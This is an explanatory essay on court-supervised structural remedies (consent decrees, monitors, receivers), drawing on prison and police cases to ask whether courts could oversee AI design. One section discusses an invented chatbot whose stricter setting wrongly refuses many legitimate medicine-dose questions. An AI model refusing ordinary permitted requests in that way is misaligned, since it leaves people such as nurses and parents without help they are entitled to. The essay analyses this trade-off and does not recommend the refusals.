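# Can courts supervise the design of AI systems? The record of consent decrees, monitors and other structural remedies

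## What a structural remedy is and how a court runs one

A structural remedy is a court order that changes how an organisation works and keeps it under the court's supervision until it complies. American judges have issued such orders for about seventy years, since the Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). They have used them to reorganise school systems, prisons, police departments and housing authorities, and have applied lighter versions to software companies. Some lawsuits now ask for orders of this kind against companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the older record is the main evidence on whether a court could run one. (Antitrust lawyers use the same phrase for breaking up a company, which is a different thing.)

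### Three kinds of order

Most successful civil suits end with an order that the defendant pay for a past harm. Once the defendant has paid, the court has nothing left to do.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and the court can enforce it with penalties. A simple injunction might forbid a factory to discharge waste into a river, and the judge then needs to know only whether the discharge has stopped. A structural remedy is a much broader injunction. Unconstitutional conditions in a jail, for example, come from its building, staffing, medical care and budget together, so a judge can't fix them by forbidding a single act. The order has to cover how the jail is run, and someone has to keep checking that the jail complies.

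Federal courts treat money as the normal remedy and injunctions as the exception. As Kelley explains in *Saving 60(b)(5)* (2015), a plaintiff who wants an injunction must show that the injury is irreparable, that money and other traditional remedies cannot relieve it, that the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest.

Many structural remedies avoid that test because the parties settle. A consent decree is a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce as a court order. The judge checks only that the decree resolves a dispute the court has power to hear, stays within the general scope of the complaint and furthers the purpose of the law behind the suit. The defendant need not admit fault. Because the decree rests partly on the defendant's agreement, it can require more than the judge could have ordered after a trial.

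### From complaint to decree

Private plaintiffs can start a case. Inmates of a Boston jail sued in 1971 and won a ruling that conditions there were unconstitutional. The litigation later reached the Supreme Court as *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Police cases more often begin with the federal government. *Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees*, a 2024 handbook by Barge, Friedman and McGough, describes the usual course. Justice Department staff ride along with officers, interview commanders, read files and watch body-camera footage. If they find reasonable cause to believe that a "pattern or practice" of unlawful conduct exists, they publish their findings, and the city usually negotiates.

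The negotiators produce a long document in numbered paragraphs covering policy, training, supervision and data. The New Orleans police decree, for example, required the department to investigate every use of force, set up a dedicated team for serious incidents and convene a board to review certain types of case. No federal law requires a police department to have such a board, but negotiators have often included one because other cities had found it useful in preventing unlawful force. Lawyers call such measures prophylactic because they go beyond what the law requires to make sure the defendant obeys it. Duties to report to the court and to admit inspectors are also prophylactic.

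### Who supervises

Courts have four main arrangements for finding out whether the organisation obeys, and they differ in how much power they take from its managers.

The lightest form of supervision is self-reporting. The defendant tells the court and the other side what it has done, and the judge acts if the other side objects. This costs little but depends on the defendant's honesty. Barge and colleagues recommend a version for the late stage of a police consent decree, in which the department audits itself and an outsider checks the audits.

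That outsider is the monitor, a person or team whom the court appoints to check and report whether the defendant is obeying the decree. Judges have other cases, and few can assess a training curriculum or a database unaided. The parties and the court may advertise for applicants, and the winning team typically includes lawyers, former police officers and statisticians. The monitor has wide access to files and raw data, reviews draft policies and tries to settle disagreements, but cannot hire, fire or discipline anyone, set the budget, decide where officers patrol or add requirements to the decree. The judge can overrule the monitor's findings. The job also contains a conflict, which Barge and colleagues discuss at length. Departments often lack the skill to write a compliant policy, so the monitor helps draft it and is then a less credible judge of it. In decrees against software companies,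 part of this work may go to a technical committee, a small group of experts who inspect the company's software and advise those enforcing the decree.

A special master is a court officer who finds facts, settles disputes or drafts plans for the judge. Under the federal rules of procedure, a master can hold hearings, compel evidence and impose some sanctions. Only the judge can hold a party in contempt, and the judge normally decides objections to the master's findings afresh. The master has power over the litigation, but managers still run the organisation.

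A receiver is a person the court puts in charge of an institution, or part of it, in place of its managers. Within limits the judge sets, a receiver can make the decisions about staff, contracts and spending that a monitor cannot. *Everything You Need to Know about Consent Decrees*, the Vera Institute of Justice's guide for general readers, describes receivership as a step for extreme cases of noncompliance.

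### How obedience becomes a score

Decrees usually aim for substantial compliance, the level of obedience at which a requirement counts as met, though the wording varies. Baltimore's decree requires "full and effective compliance". The city must show that it has put each material requirement into policy, trained its staff and carried the requirement out in practice, and that policing has improved.

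A decree's text seldom specifies how often officers must follow a rule before a city has "carried it out in practice". Barge and colleagues sensibly explain that the right test depends on policies and databases that the department has not yet created when the lawyers sign. So the monitor later works out compliance measures in consultation with the parties. These are stated tests, often percentages, for scoring a requirement.

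Suppose a decree says "Supervisors shall review use-of-force reports within 30 days", and the monitor and the parties agree that 95% on time will count as compliance. Officers file 500 reports in the year. A computer could check the dates, but the monitor's team has to open files to find out whether the supervisor watched the video or merely clicked a box. Opening all 500 would take too long, so the team draws a random sample. According to Barge and colleagues, 218 files would give 95% confidence that the result lies within five percentage points of the figure for all 500. Large departments are not much harder to sample, since 20,000 reports would require only 377 files for the same precision. With 60 of the 500 files, the team would have 90% confidence and a margin of ten points.

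The team reads its 218 files and finds a genuine review within 30 days in 205 of them, or 94.0%. The department needed 208 to pass, so it fails by three files. But the five-point margin of error is a worst case, which applies when a department complies about half the time. At 94% the margin is nearer 2.4 points, which puts the true rate for all 500 reports between about 91.7% and 96.4%, so the true rate could be either above or below the passing mark.

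A monitor with a rigid threshold would record a failure anyway. Barge and colleagues advise against rigid thresholds, and equally against what critics call "finger-in-the-wind" monitoring, in which an expert announces a conclusion without a stated method. Baltimore's monitors chose something in between:

- At 95% or above they find initial compliance unless other evidence starkly contradicts it.
- From 85% up to 95% they treat compliance as possible and weigh the other evidence.
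- Below 85% they refuse to certify unless other evidence points definitively the other way.

The monitor also considers how serious the lapses were, whether the department caught and corrected them itself, and whether performance is improving. This requires someone to examine each of the 13 failures in the example. Thirteen late reviews of minor scuffles would be a clerical problem, but if one of the incidents was a fatal shooting, 94% would be a poor summary of the year. The drawback of this flexible method is that a department cannot know in advance exactly what will satisfy the monitor.

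If the requirement passes, Baltimore's monitors mark it 4d ("initial compliance") on a scale from 0 (not assessed) to 5b (sustained compliance). Its section of the decree reaches 5a only when every requirement there has passed. Monitors also run outcome assessments to measure whether policing has changed, because a department could review every report on time while its officers kept using unlawful force. These assessments track, for instance, how many people officers injure and how often a frisk turns up a weapon.

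Most police decrees call for public reports at least twice a year, but the information in them can be old. A monitoring team assessing one calendar year may have to wait until the following March or April for investigations to close, and may file its findings near the end of that year, almost two years after the earliest incidents.

### Disputes and contempt

The monitor first tries to settle disagreements informally. If that fails, the parties can take the matter to the judge. The judge may meet with them privately in chambers or hold a formal hearing, and may then order a course of action.

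A court can enforce its order by holding a party that disobeys it in contempt, which allows fines and stronger measures. The fines can be large, as in the case that led to the Supreme Court's *Horne v. Flores* (2009). A federal court had found that Arizona's funding for pupils learning English in the border town of Nogales was arbitrary, and later extended its order to the whole state. In December 2005, after the state missed a deadline, the court held it in contempt and set fines that rose from $500,000 to $2 million a day. Arizona had run up more than $20 million in fines by March 2006, when the legislature passed a funding bill that the court found inadequate.

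### Changing and ending a decree

Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a federal court to release a party from an order when "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable". Judges have had to supply most of that phrase's meaning. In 1932, in a case about meat-packing companies, the Supreme Court demanded a "clear showing of grievous wrong" before it would alter a consent decree. Kelley reads the early cases as treating a decree like a contract, with the Court holding the companies to the bargain they had made.

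*Rufo* loosened the rule for public institutions. In 1979 the county agreed to replace Boston's 1848 jail with a new one containing 309 single cells. The plan relied on a forecast that the number of male prisoners would fall from 245 to 226, but the number rose. Construction had not begun by 1984, and the judge enlarged the plan in 1985. In 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells, and the judge refused, citing the 1932 standard.

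The Supreme Court set the refusal aside and established a two-step test. The party seeking to modify the decree must first show a significant change in fact or law. A change in fact qualifies if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing the decree unmodified would harm the public. Inconvenience is not enough, and a party that foresaw the trouble when it signed carries a heavy burden. The proposed modification must then be suitably tailored to the change. The judge may not use it to reduce the decree to the constitutional minimum, but should give significant weight to the views of the local officials who must carry it out. Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but objected to part of the reasoning. She wrote that the trial judge had supervised the decree since 1979 and understood the jail better than any appeals court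 could.

*Horne* concerned ending an order altogether. The lower courts had asked whether Arizona had fixed the funding defect identified in 2000. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this question was too narrow, because the state might by then be obeying the federal statute in other ways, such as through better teaching methods or smaller classes. The Court said that once a "durable remedy" is in place, continued enforcement is "not only unnecessary, but improper". The majority worried that long decrees bind elected officials to their predecessors' policies, and that some officials are glad to lose such cases because a court order protects their budgets.

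Kelley accepts those worries as legitimate but argues that *Horne* made court orders too easy to escape. Kelley also argues that it left lower courts unsure what a durable remedy is and whether the ruling covers injunctions won at trial as well as consent decrees. For companies the uncertainty is older, since Goldfarb's *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (1997) found lower courts divided over how far the flexible test applies outside institutional reform. Much of the reasoning in *Horne* applies poorly to companies, which have no voters whose choices a decree could frustrate.

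Termination is the end of a decree by its own terms, by statute or by the judge's decision. It usually follows a year or two in which the defendant must stay in compliance. One or both parties then ask the judge to close the case, sometimes section by section. Congress added separate rules for prisons in the Prison Litigation Reform Act. The Justice Department wrote in its 2021 rules for monitors that a consent decree "cannot last forever", but some fall out of use without being formally ended. Parkin (2017), in *Aging Injunctions and the Legacy of Institutional Reform Litigation*, notes that some of these injunctions go unenforced and others are entirely forgotten.

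Three problems recur at almost every step of this procedure. The first is the expertise gap between what a court must understand to write and enforce an order and what it and its appointees know. The second is duration. The new Boston jail opened 19 years after the inmates sued, and the Arizona case was 17 years old when the Supreme Court sent it back for more hearings. The third is compliance gaming, which means improving the score on a compliance measure without improving the underlying conduct, as when a supervisor approves a stack of unread force reports on the twenty-ninth day.

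## The theoretical dispute over whether judges can reform institutions

Critics of structural remedies argue that running an institution is the wrong kind of problem for a court, that a judge can't learn enough to do it, and that even a well-informed judge would be making decisions that belong to elected officials. These objections are largely independent, so a defender of structural remedies has to answer all three. Legal scholars have disagreed since the 1970s over whether better procedure could solve these problems or whether they are inherent in judges running institutions.

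### Problems in which everything moves at once

*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller 1978), by the Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller, is the classic statement of the first premise. Fuller began with how people take part in a decision. They vote in elections and bargain over contracts. In court, they present evidence and reasoned argument to someone who must listen and whose decision must stand up to reason. Fuller argued that a task is unsuitable for a court if that kind of participation would lose its meaning.

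Fuller's first example of what he called a polycentric, or many-centred, task was dividing a collection of paintings left to two museums "in equal shares". A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the lawyers cannot argue over any one picture separately. Fuller compared such tasks to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension everywhere and a pull twice as hard produces a different pattern of tension, not just a stronger version of the first.

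A court that tried to set the price of aluminium would have the same trouble on a larger scale, because any change would alter the demand for steel, plastics and wood. The change would affect many people, and the court might not know which of them to hear until it had picked a figure, because a three-cent rise and a four-cent rise would have different effects.

Fuller thought almost every case was polycentric to some degree. If a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing, the ruling may imply that the railway should build underpasses along the whole line, and building them might kill more people than the underpasses would save. The question is when a case becomes so polycentric that a court should stay out. Fuller thought only management and contract were suitable methods for problems beyond that point.

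Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, read Fuller's argument in manuscript and answered it before it was printed. His article, *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (Chayes, 1976), became the sixth or seventh most cited in any American law journal, according to *Beyond the Hero Judge* (Schlanger, 1999). Chayes conceded most of what Fuller said about the form of these cases. He observed that in suits over schools, prisons and mental hospitals, the parties were numerous and changing, the important facts were predictions, and the lawyers negotiated the remedy. The judge had become a "policy planner and manager". Fuller had expected a judge with a polycentric task to drift into mediation, and Chayes found judges doing just that. They disagreed about whether this mattered. Fuller thought such work depended on the moral authority that courts earn by deciding ordinary cases, and that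 too much of it would use up that authority. Chayes replied that officials of every kind have always exercised a "large and messy admixture of powers", and wanted to judge the practice by how it worked.

In *Destabilization Rights* (2004), the legal scholars Charles Sabel and William Simon challenged the premise by pointing out that ordinary private lawsuits are polycentric too. A negligence ruling can raise the cost of a product, shift demand to other goods and speed up or stall a technology, and the court sees only a fraction of the relevant information. Yet few people conclude that courts should stop hearing negligence claims. Courts have also reorganised whole businesses. Chayes noted that federal judges, acting through receivers, restructured more than 1,000 railroads between 1870 and 1933. *Courts As Institutional Reformers* (2017) develops the comparison with modern bankruptcy.

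Fuller treated polycentricity as a question of degree. This reply refutes the claim that courts must avoid polycentric problems altogether, which he never made, but it is less effective against his actual position. A manufacturer that loses a negligence case decides for itself how to change the product, so a manager still works out how each change affects everything else. A judge who writes the new design takes over that job. Bankruptcy is easier for a different reason. Most creditors want money, so the court can compare their claims in a common unit.

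### Testing the premise on a chatbot's refusals

A chatbot's developer must decide how readily the chatbot refuses requests that might be dangerous. In an invented example, users send it a million questions a day about doses of medicine, and 1,000 of these come from people who intend to hurt themselves or someone else. At its current setting, the chatbot refuses 60% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. A stricter setting would raise those rates to 90% and 5%. It would stop 300 more harmful requests a day and wrongly refuse 39,960 more legitimate ones, or about 133 for each additional harmful request stopped.

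That trade-off between two quantities isn't enough to make the problem polycentric, since judges routinely weigh one harm against another. But the effects would spread. Some users would rephrase the question and get an answer anyway. Others, possibly including the people the judge meant to protect, would switch to a rival product with weaker safeguards. Nurses, parents and novelists would each lose something different. Retraining the model to be cautious about doses might also make it evasive about addiction or drug interactions. An intermediate setting would produce a different mix of these effects and affect different people, much like Fuller's three-cent and four-cent price rises.

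The choice of setting is strongly polycentric by Fuller's test. A much more ordinary question is whether a company was negligent when its chatbot told a user who had announced a suicide plan what dose would be lethal. A court can answer that without choosing a setting. The difficulty arises if the judge wants a remedy that goes beyond damages.

A judge could leave the setting to the company's engineers and order only that harmful answers stay below one measured rate and wrongful refusals below another. The engineers would have to manage the side effects. Somebody would still have to choose the two rates, perhaps without knowing whether any available model could meet both. That choice depends partly on how much inconvenience to many people is worth accepting to protect a few, a judgment that engineering skill doesn't equip anyone to make.

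### What the judge gets to see

In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), Donald Horowitz argued that the people who sue may not be typical of the people a ruling affects. In a suit over a chatbot, for example, people injured by its answers would be in court, but people whose questions it wrongly refused probably would not. Horowitz also argued that trials evolved to establish what happened between particular parties, whereas policy depends on general patterns of behaviour, and that courts have no routine way of finding out how their rulings turned out.

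According to Sabel and Simon, Horowitz and other early critics also argued that a court's power is too narrow, because it reaches only the parties while an agency's troubles involve many other institutions. They also considered it too shallow, because orders bind mainly senior officials while the conduct at issue happens far below them.

Chayes thought courts might have "unsuspected advantages" in gathering information. Each side has a strong incentive to find evidence and to attack the other's. The judge can hire independent experts, and the information that reaches the court hasn't passed through the layers of a bureaucracy. Unlike an agency, a court must respond when someone brings a complaint. If people are absent from the case, the judge can refuse to proceed until they join, appoint someone to represent them, or send notices to a sample of them to find out whether their interests diverge.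 A judge in the chatbot case could appoint a lawyer to represent the refused users, but that wouldn't make it easier to predict what a new setting would do.

Chayes called his own list of advantages one-sided. He doubted that an unspecialised trial judge could make the predictions these cases require, and he saw little basis for a court to weigh competing claims on public money. He described the results of school desegregation as "at best mixed". He called the article a set of preliminary hypotheses and asked that the debate be based on what was happening in actual cases.

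### Who should decide

Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod gave the best-known version of the third premise in *Democracy by Decree* (2003). They accept that courts should protect rights, but object that institutional decrees go much further and hand control of policy and budgets to a small group of plaintiffs' lawyers, court appointees and agency officials who bargain largely in private. A newly elected mayor inherits the decree, a concern the majority later raised in *Horne*.

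Owen Fiss had already given the most ambitious answer in *The Forms of Justice* (1979). He argued that courts exist mainly to give concrete meaning to constitutional values, and only secondarily to settle private disputes. Large bureaucracies can threaten those values, so declaring a right is not enough if the judge leaves the bureaucracy unchanged. In his view, judges earn the authority to reform it by being independent, hearing grievances they would not choose to hear, and giving reasons.

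In *Judicial Policy Making and the Modern State* (1998), a study of prison litigation, Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin argued that judges make policy as a normal part of their job and should admit it. The constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments does not specify cell sizes or medical staffing, so judges took many of their standards from the corrections profession. Abram Chayes doubted that democratic theory requires courts to defer to majorities when the victims are prisoners and mental patients, who have little other access to power.

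Sandler and Schoenbrod's democratic objection, like the reasoning in *Horne*, is much weaker when the defendant is a company. But the defenders' case is weaker too. Suits against AI companies will rest mostly on statutes and ordinary duties of care, where Fiss's appeal to constitutional values is less persuasive, and most chatbot users can vote, lobby or switch to another product. The democratic objection can still apply in another form if a legislature has given the problem to a regulator and a court takes it over.

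### Command-style and experimentalist decrees

Sabel and Simon believe that much of this criticism is aimed at a kind of order that judges have been abandoning, which they call command-and-control. Its drafters, with the judge or a special master taking a strong lead, try to put every important instruction into one decree that is hard to change. Compliance means doing what the decree prescribes, such as maintaining a staffing level or keeping to an inspection schedule.

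The newer kind of decree, which Sabel and Simon call experimentalist, sets goals and leaves the defendant wide discretion over how to reach them. It specifies how to measure performance, both against the defendant's own commitments and against comparable institutions. The parties and others with a stake in the outcome revise the goals and measures as results come in. The judge's main contribution is to declare that the existing situation is unlawful and cannot continue, which they call destabilization. Managers who fear losing their independence, and don't know what will happen if they fail, have a reason to negotiate.

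A command-style decree might list the subjects the chatbot must refuse to answer questions about. An experimentalist decree would require the company to publish its rates of harmful answers and wrongful refusals, compare them with its rivals' rates, and keep revising its methods and targets.

Sabel and Simon's clearest example is a 1998 settlement over violence by guards in the maximum-security units of New York City's jails. The jails had to write new policies with the help of two experts and to record and investigate each use of force. The records showed that many fights started when inmates refused to close the food slots in their cells, often to protest that staff had ignored legitimate requests. The department trained guards to respond to requests, assigned counsellors to the unit and moved repeat refusers to specially designed cells. A judge drafting rules in advance would probably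 not have anticipated the problem with food slots. The court later ended the settlement based on improvements in injuries, uses of force and other measures. Sabel and Simon concede that the court did not compare the results with those of other jails or explain why the latest figures were good enough.

In practice, decrees mix the two styles. A 2002 settlement over medical care in California's prisons let the state write and revise its own policies, and doctors could depart from them by recording a reason consistent with professional standards. The parties and their experts then drew up an audit with about 125 items, many of them rules in the older style, such as time limits for seeing patients. Sabel and Simon thought the settlement promising, but by 2006 a receiver was running the prisons' medical system.

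They limit their claims for the newer approach, noting that command-style orders worked well where the bad practices were few and easy to describe, as with torture in prisons and segregation in the countywide school districts of the rural South. They also cite Jennifer Hochschild's finding that the most successful desegregation orders in the North were specific and quick, and that consulting everyone slowed desegregation in Boston. The trend is hard to interpret. About a third of prison orders covered twelve or more subjects in 1984, compared with a fifth in 1995. But narrower orders aren't necessarily experimentalist, and the cases had shifted from overcrowding, which a judge can limit with a number, to medical care, for which specific instructions are much harder to write.

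In theory, the experimentalist decree answers all three premises. Managers deal with the web, the judge needs to know less about running the institution, and the people who live under the rules help to write them. But the decree's success depends almost entirely on measurement. A defendant can meet every target without solving the problem, just as it could obey every rule in a command-style decree without solving it, and it may have helped to choose the targets. The judge's lack of expertise then becomes a problem in telling whether a jail is well run, rather than in deciding how to run it.

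### How much a monitor may write

Sabel and Simon described the federal scoring system for public housing as part of the move towards measuring performance. The New York City Housing Authority, landlord to at least 400,000 people, cheated that system for years. The authority admitted to inflating its inspection scores and had given staff a list of "Quick Fix Tips" for deceiving inspectors. According to the government's complaint, staff shut off a building's water to hide leaks and put up false walls in front of dilapidated rooms. Federal prosecutors sued in June 2018 and filed a consent decree that the authority and the city had already signed.

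The proposed decree was close to a pure experimentalist design. It ordered the authority to obey health and safety rules on lead paint, mould, heating, lifts and pests, and left most of the detail for later. A monitor would write numerical benchmarks, which would bind the authority once the government had approved and filed them. The authority and the monitor would then agree on plans for meeting them, and if they couldn't agree, the monitor could write the plan alone. The judge could reject a contested benchmark or plan only if it was "arbitrary or capricious", which very few are found to be.

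Pauley (2018), in *United States of America v. New York City Housing Authority*, refused to approve the proposed consent decree. Judge Pauley did not object to monitors as such, and agreed that trying to list every required act would be a "fool's errand". But federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do, without referring to the complaint, and this one told the authority to remedy "the conditions described in the Complaint". The signatories were already arguing over whether the authority had broken the paragraph on lead-safe work, and that uncertainty would make it hard for a judge to hold anyone in contempt.

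Pauley's second objection was to delegation, because a court may use a master or monitor to help it but may not let one displace it. He contrasted the proposal with the decree on New York's stop-and-frisk policing, under which a monitor developed reforms and the court approved them. On his reasoning, a monitor may draft the rules, but the judge must properly review them before they become binding.

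Pauley also thought the work belonged to the federal housing department rather than a court. Congress had given the department strong powers over failing authorities, including the power to take them over, and the decree would have reduced it to a minor role while a court did its work. He foresaw supervising the authority indefinitely, "a role that judges are ill-equipped to assume", with no cap on the monitor's costs. The two sides also disagreed about the monitor's role. Prosecutors wanted someone who could intervene to fix problems, while the authority's interim chair warned of a "creeping monitorship". In January 2019 the housing department, the city and the authority signed an agreement that appointed a monitor without a court decree.

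One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, though Pauley relied on appeals court decisions that do bind trial courts in New York. Some judges are less willing than others to appoint monitors, and the judge hearing *New Mexico v. Meta*, a state's suit against the social media company, refused to appoint one. For AI, Pauley's ruling exposes a conflict between two of the theories above. The best answer to polycentricity is to settle the details later and keep revising them, and a decree on chatbots would need new tests whenever the company released a new model. But if the judge has to review each new test properly, the judge needs the technical knowledge that the experimentalist design was supposed to make unnecessary.

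### What evidence could settle

Some of this dispute is about what courts are for. Fuller and Fiss could have agreed on every fact about a prison decree and still disagreed about whether a judge should have issued it. Similarly, people could agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one injury.

Other claims are predictions that case histories can test. If Horowitz is right, judges should often be surprised by the effects of their orders and slow to find out about them. Case histories can show whether that happened, and whether the monitors and experts whom Chayes relied on caught the mistakes. Researchers can also check whether decrees outlast the problems that justified them and whether elected officials lose real control over spending, as Sandler and Schoenbrod's account implies. Sabel and Simon's claim is the most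 useful to test because it compares two kinds of decree. They expect decrees that set goals and measure results to improve conditions more than decrees that prescribe conduct, without more cheating. They offered this prediction with "cautious optimism", based on what they called casual observation.

A fair assessment compares a supervised institution with how it would have fared without the court. Judges tend to intervene in the worst institutions, so a jail that is still bad after ten years of supervision may be better than it would otherwise have been, and one that has improved might have improved anyway. The realistic alternative to a court is also seldom a competent manager who is free to act. In New York, it was a federal department that had ample powers over failing housing authorities but, as a Senate committee had complained as early as 1992, rarely used them.

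## Case histories from prisons and jails

Judges in Texas, California, New York and Alabama have supervised prisons or jails for years, with different kinds of outside help. Case histories can show how a change came about, including who found the problem, who resisted and what the court did next, but not what would have happened without the order.

### Texas: a special master and a violent transition

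In 1972 David Ruiz, a prisoner in Texas, sent a federal court a handwritten complaint about his treatment. Judge William Wayne Justice combined it with other prisoners' complaints as *Ruiz v. Estelle*. The trial began in 1978 and lasted 159 days, with 349 witnesses. In December 1980 the judge ruled that conditions across the state's prisons, which held more than 25,000 people, were unconstitutional. Two or three men shared cells meant for one. Texas had about one guard for every twelve prisoners. To make up for the shortage, officials used prisoners called "building tenders" to control other prisoners, often by force.

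The judge's orders covered crowding, staffing, medical care, discipline and access to lawyers. He appointed a special master to oversee them, Vincent Nathan, an Ohio lawyer who had done similar work in other prison cases. Nathan's staff interviewed prisoners and guards inside the prisons. State officials denied that they relied on building tenders, but Nathan's office reported in 1981 that the practice continued, which the judge could hardly have established from the courtroom. The state agreed to abolish the practice in 1982. Meanwhile, an appeals court upheld the main ruling but struck out some of the remedies, including single cells.

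Texas removed the building tenders before it had hired enough guards to replace them. Gangs grew, and prisoners killed 52 other prisoners in 1984 and 1985. The killings fell sharply after officials began locking suspected gang members in segregation in late 1985. This sequence fits the view that the court destroyed a brutal form of order with nothing ready to replace it, the kind of side effect Fuller warned of with his image of the spider's web. But crowding and the state's slow hiring also contributed, and a case history can't show how many of the deaths were due to each cause.

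At the end of 1986 the judge held the state in contempt and threatened fines of about $800,000 a day, which the state avoided by moving to comply. The case closed in 2002, thirty years after Ruiz's complaint. By then Texas was spending many times more on its prisons, but it also held more than 130,000 people, so we can't tell from its budgets how much the court's orders cost.

### The Prison Litigation Reform Act

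Congress changed the rules partway through the Texas case with the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996. Under the Act, a federal judge may grant an injunction over prison conditions only after finding that it is "narrowly drawn", extends no further than necessary to correct the violation of a federal right, and is the "least intrusive means" of correcting it. The judge must also give substantial weight to any harm the injunction would cause to public safety or the operation of the criminal justice system.

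The same test applies to consent decrees, so a prison decree that fails it is invalid even if both sides want it. The parties can still sign a private settlement that doesn't meet the test, but they can't ask the federal court to enforce it.

The Act also gives prison officials a regular chance to end supervision. Either side may ask the court to terminate an order two years after approving it, and again one year after each refusal. The judge must end the order unless the judge finds in writing, based on the record, that it remains necessary to correct a "current and ongoing violation" and still meets the three-part test. Past violations or unfinished requirements of the decree are not enough to keep the order in place. If the judge takes too long, the order is automatically suspended until the judge rules.

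Texas used this rule. In 1999 the judge refused to end the case because he found continuing violations, but in 2001 an appeals court ruled that his findings were not specific enough to justify keeping the orders.

Orders to release prisoners must meet further requirements. Only a panel of three judges can issue one, and only after a less intrusive order has failed and the state has had reasonable time to comply. The panel must find by clear and convincing evidence that crowding is the primary cause of the violation and that no other remedy will correct it.

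### California: a receiver runs the medical system

California prisoners sued over medical care in 2001, in the case that became *Brown v. Plata*. A 2002 settlement left the state in charge, with court experts advising and auditing. By 2005 Judge Thelton Henderson had concluded that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days, on average, and that the state could not fix the problem itself. He decided to take control of medical care away from the prison system's managers.

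Robert Sillen, who had run a county hospital system, became receiver in April 2006. He had the powers of the official he replaced, including hiring, firing and contracting, and could ask the judge to set aside state laws that obstructed his work. He used that power to raise pay for doctors and nurses. J. Clark Kelso, a law professor with experience in state government, took over in 2008. The job required knowledge of both hospital management and state government.

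Even a receiver couldn't overcome the crowding. California's prisons held more than 170,000 people at their peak in 2006, in buildings designed for about 80,000. The legislature controlled the money for new clinics, and Kelso went to court in 2008 seeking $8 billion for construction. In 2009 a three-judge panel ordered the state to cut the prison population to 137.5% of design capacity. The Supreme Court upheld that order five to four in 2011, citing vacancy rates of 25% for physicians and 54% for psychiatrists. The state reached the target in early 2015, mainly by keeping people convicted of less serious crimes in county jails and by shortening some sentences.

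The effect on deaths depends on which deaths one counts. Reviewers classed 18 deaths as preventable in 2006 and only 3 in 2007, which the dissenting justices cited as evidence that care was improving without releases. Including "possibly preventable" deaths, the total rose from 66 to 68 over the same year, then fell to 46 by 2009. Both series rest on doctors' judgments about individual files, and the fall by 2009 came before the court's population limit took effect. It is reasonable to credit the receiver with some of the improvement, since he changed who treated the prisoners and how, but the size of his contribution is much harder to establish.

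The change was expensive. The Pew Charitable Trusts calculated that California spent $19,796 per prisoner on health care in 2015, more than three times what the median state spent. The receivership was still open in 2025, 19 years after it began, although the court had by then returned medical care at many prisons to the state.

### Rikers Island: more orders and more violence

*Nunez v. City of New York* was the sixth class action over guards' violence in New York City's jails, most of which are on Rikers Island. The city settled in October 2015. The consent decree had 318 provisions, according to a 2016 commentary in CityLand, a publication on New York City law. Before a team of guards forced a prisoner out of a cell, for instance, a trained camera operator had to film the team leader explaining the plan and each member describing their role.

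In the commentary, a co-author of David Schoenbrod predicted that the city might greatly reduce violence and still remain under supervision for decades because it failed on such details. The decree required two years of substantial compliance before it could end, and Judge Laura Taylor Swain treated the city as having waived its right to seek termination before then. The commentary argued that one mayor can't waive a right that Congress gave to later mayors.

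The monitor, Steve J. Martin, started as a correctional officer and was a lawyer for the Texas prison system during *Ruiz*. The city pays for him and his team of specialists. His first report, in May 2016, found no outright noncompliance and was "cautiously optimistic".

The violence then got worse. Swain's *Opinion and Order on Motion for Contempt* (2024) lists 4,652 uses of force in 2016, 8,184 in 2021 and 6,784 in 2023. Because the jail population fell by more than a third, the monthly rate per 100 people rose faster than the count, from 3.96 in 2016 to 9.33 in 2023. Stabbings and slashings rose from 159 in 2016 to 468 in 2022. Nineteen people died in custody in 2022 and nine in 2023.

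City officials offered other explanations for the increase, saying that bail reform in 2020 had left the jails with more people accused of violent crimes, that detainees were staying longer, that new cameras caught more incidents, and that a 2017 policy had changed the definition of force. Swain found no evidence that any of these accounted for it. Her finding was enough to decide whether the city had obeyed her orders, but it isn't an estimate of how violent the jails would have been without those orders. The bail reform explanation is plausible enough that a researcher would want to test it.

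The monitor made over 700 recommendations, and the court added three remedial orders in 2020 and 2021, all with the city's consent. By March 2022 Martin's team was using Fuller's word, describing "a polycentric problem" unlike any it had seen in another jail system. Failures in staffing, supervision, security and discipline each made the others harder to fix. A few months earlier the team had warned that pursuing hundreds of provisions without priorities would "simply immobilize the Department". That partly supports the critics' complaint about detail. They had also feared that the decree's length would keep a reformed jail under supervision, which did not happen. In June 2022 the court approved a plan that put four basic problems first and left the earlier orders in force. A year later the monitor found no substantial progress on the plan either.

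### What officials did not tell the monitor

A monitor learns most of what happens in a jail from the people who run it. In May 2023 Martin's team told the court about five deaths and serious injuries within roughly a month, and questioned whether officials were reporting such events promptly and accurately. *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager* (Swain, 2025) records that the city's lawyers admitted officials had sometimes not made required reports or consulted the monitor, but called these "errors" and denied there was a pattern.

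In January 2023, New York City's correction department issued a memo that let staff leave certain violent incidents unreported. Recorded stabbings and slashings fell 49% from January to February, with no change in security that could explain it. The monitor therefore couldn't verify the apparent improvement that year. The death toll is also uncertain. Prison Legal News' *Ongoing Detainee Deaths Push Rikers Island into Federal Court Receivership* cites a journalists' count of at least 120 deaths from 2014 to 2022, while the department reported 68.

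That November, officials opened a special housing unit for people suspected of arson without giving the monitor the notice the decree required. He heard about it from an anonymous source the next day. The department closed the unit within 24 hours of opening it, and Swain held the city in contempt. A new commissioner, appointed in December 2023, worked much more openly with the monitor.

### An outside manager

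The detainees' lawyers and the federal government asked for a receiver in November 2023. A year later Swain held the city in contempt of 18 provisions, and the city mostly did not dispute the facts. For example, the department had to finish full investigations into uses of force within 120 days but had met that deadline in only 8% of cases.

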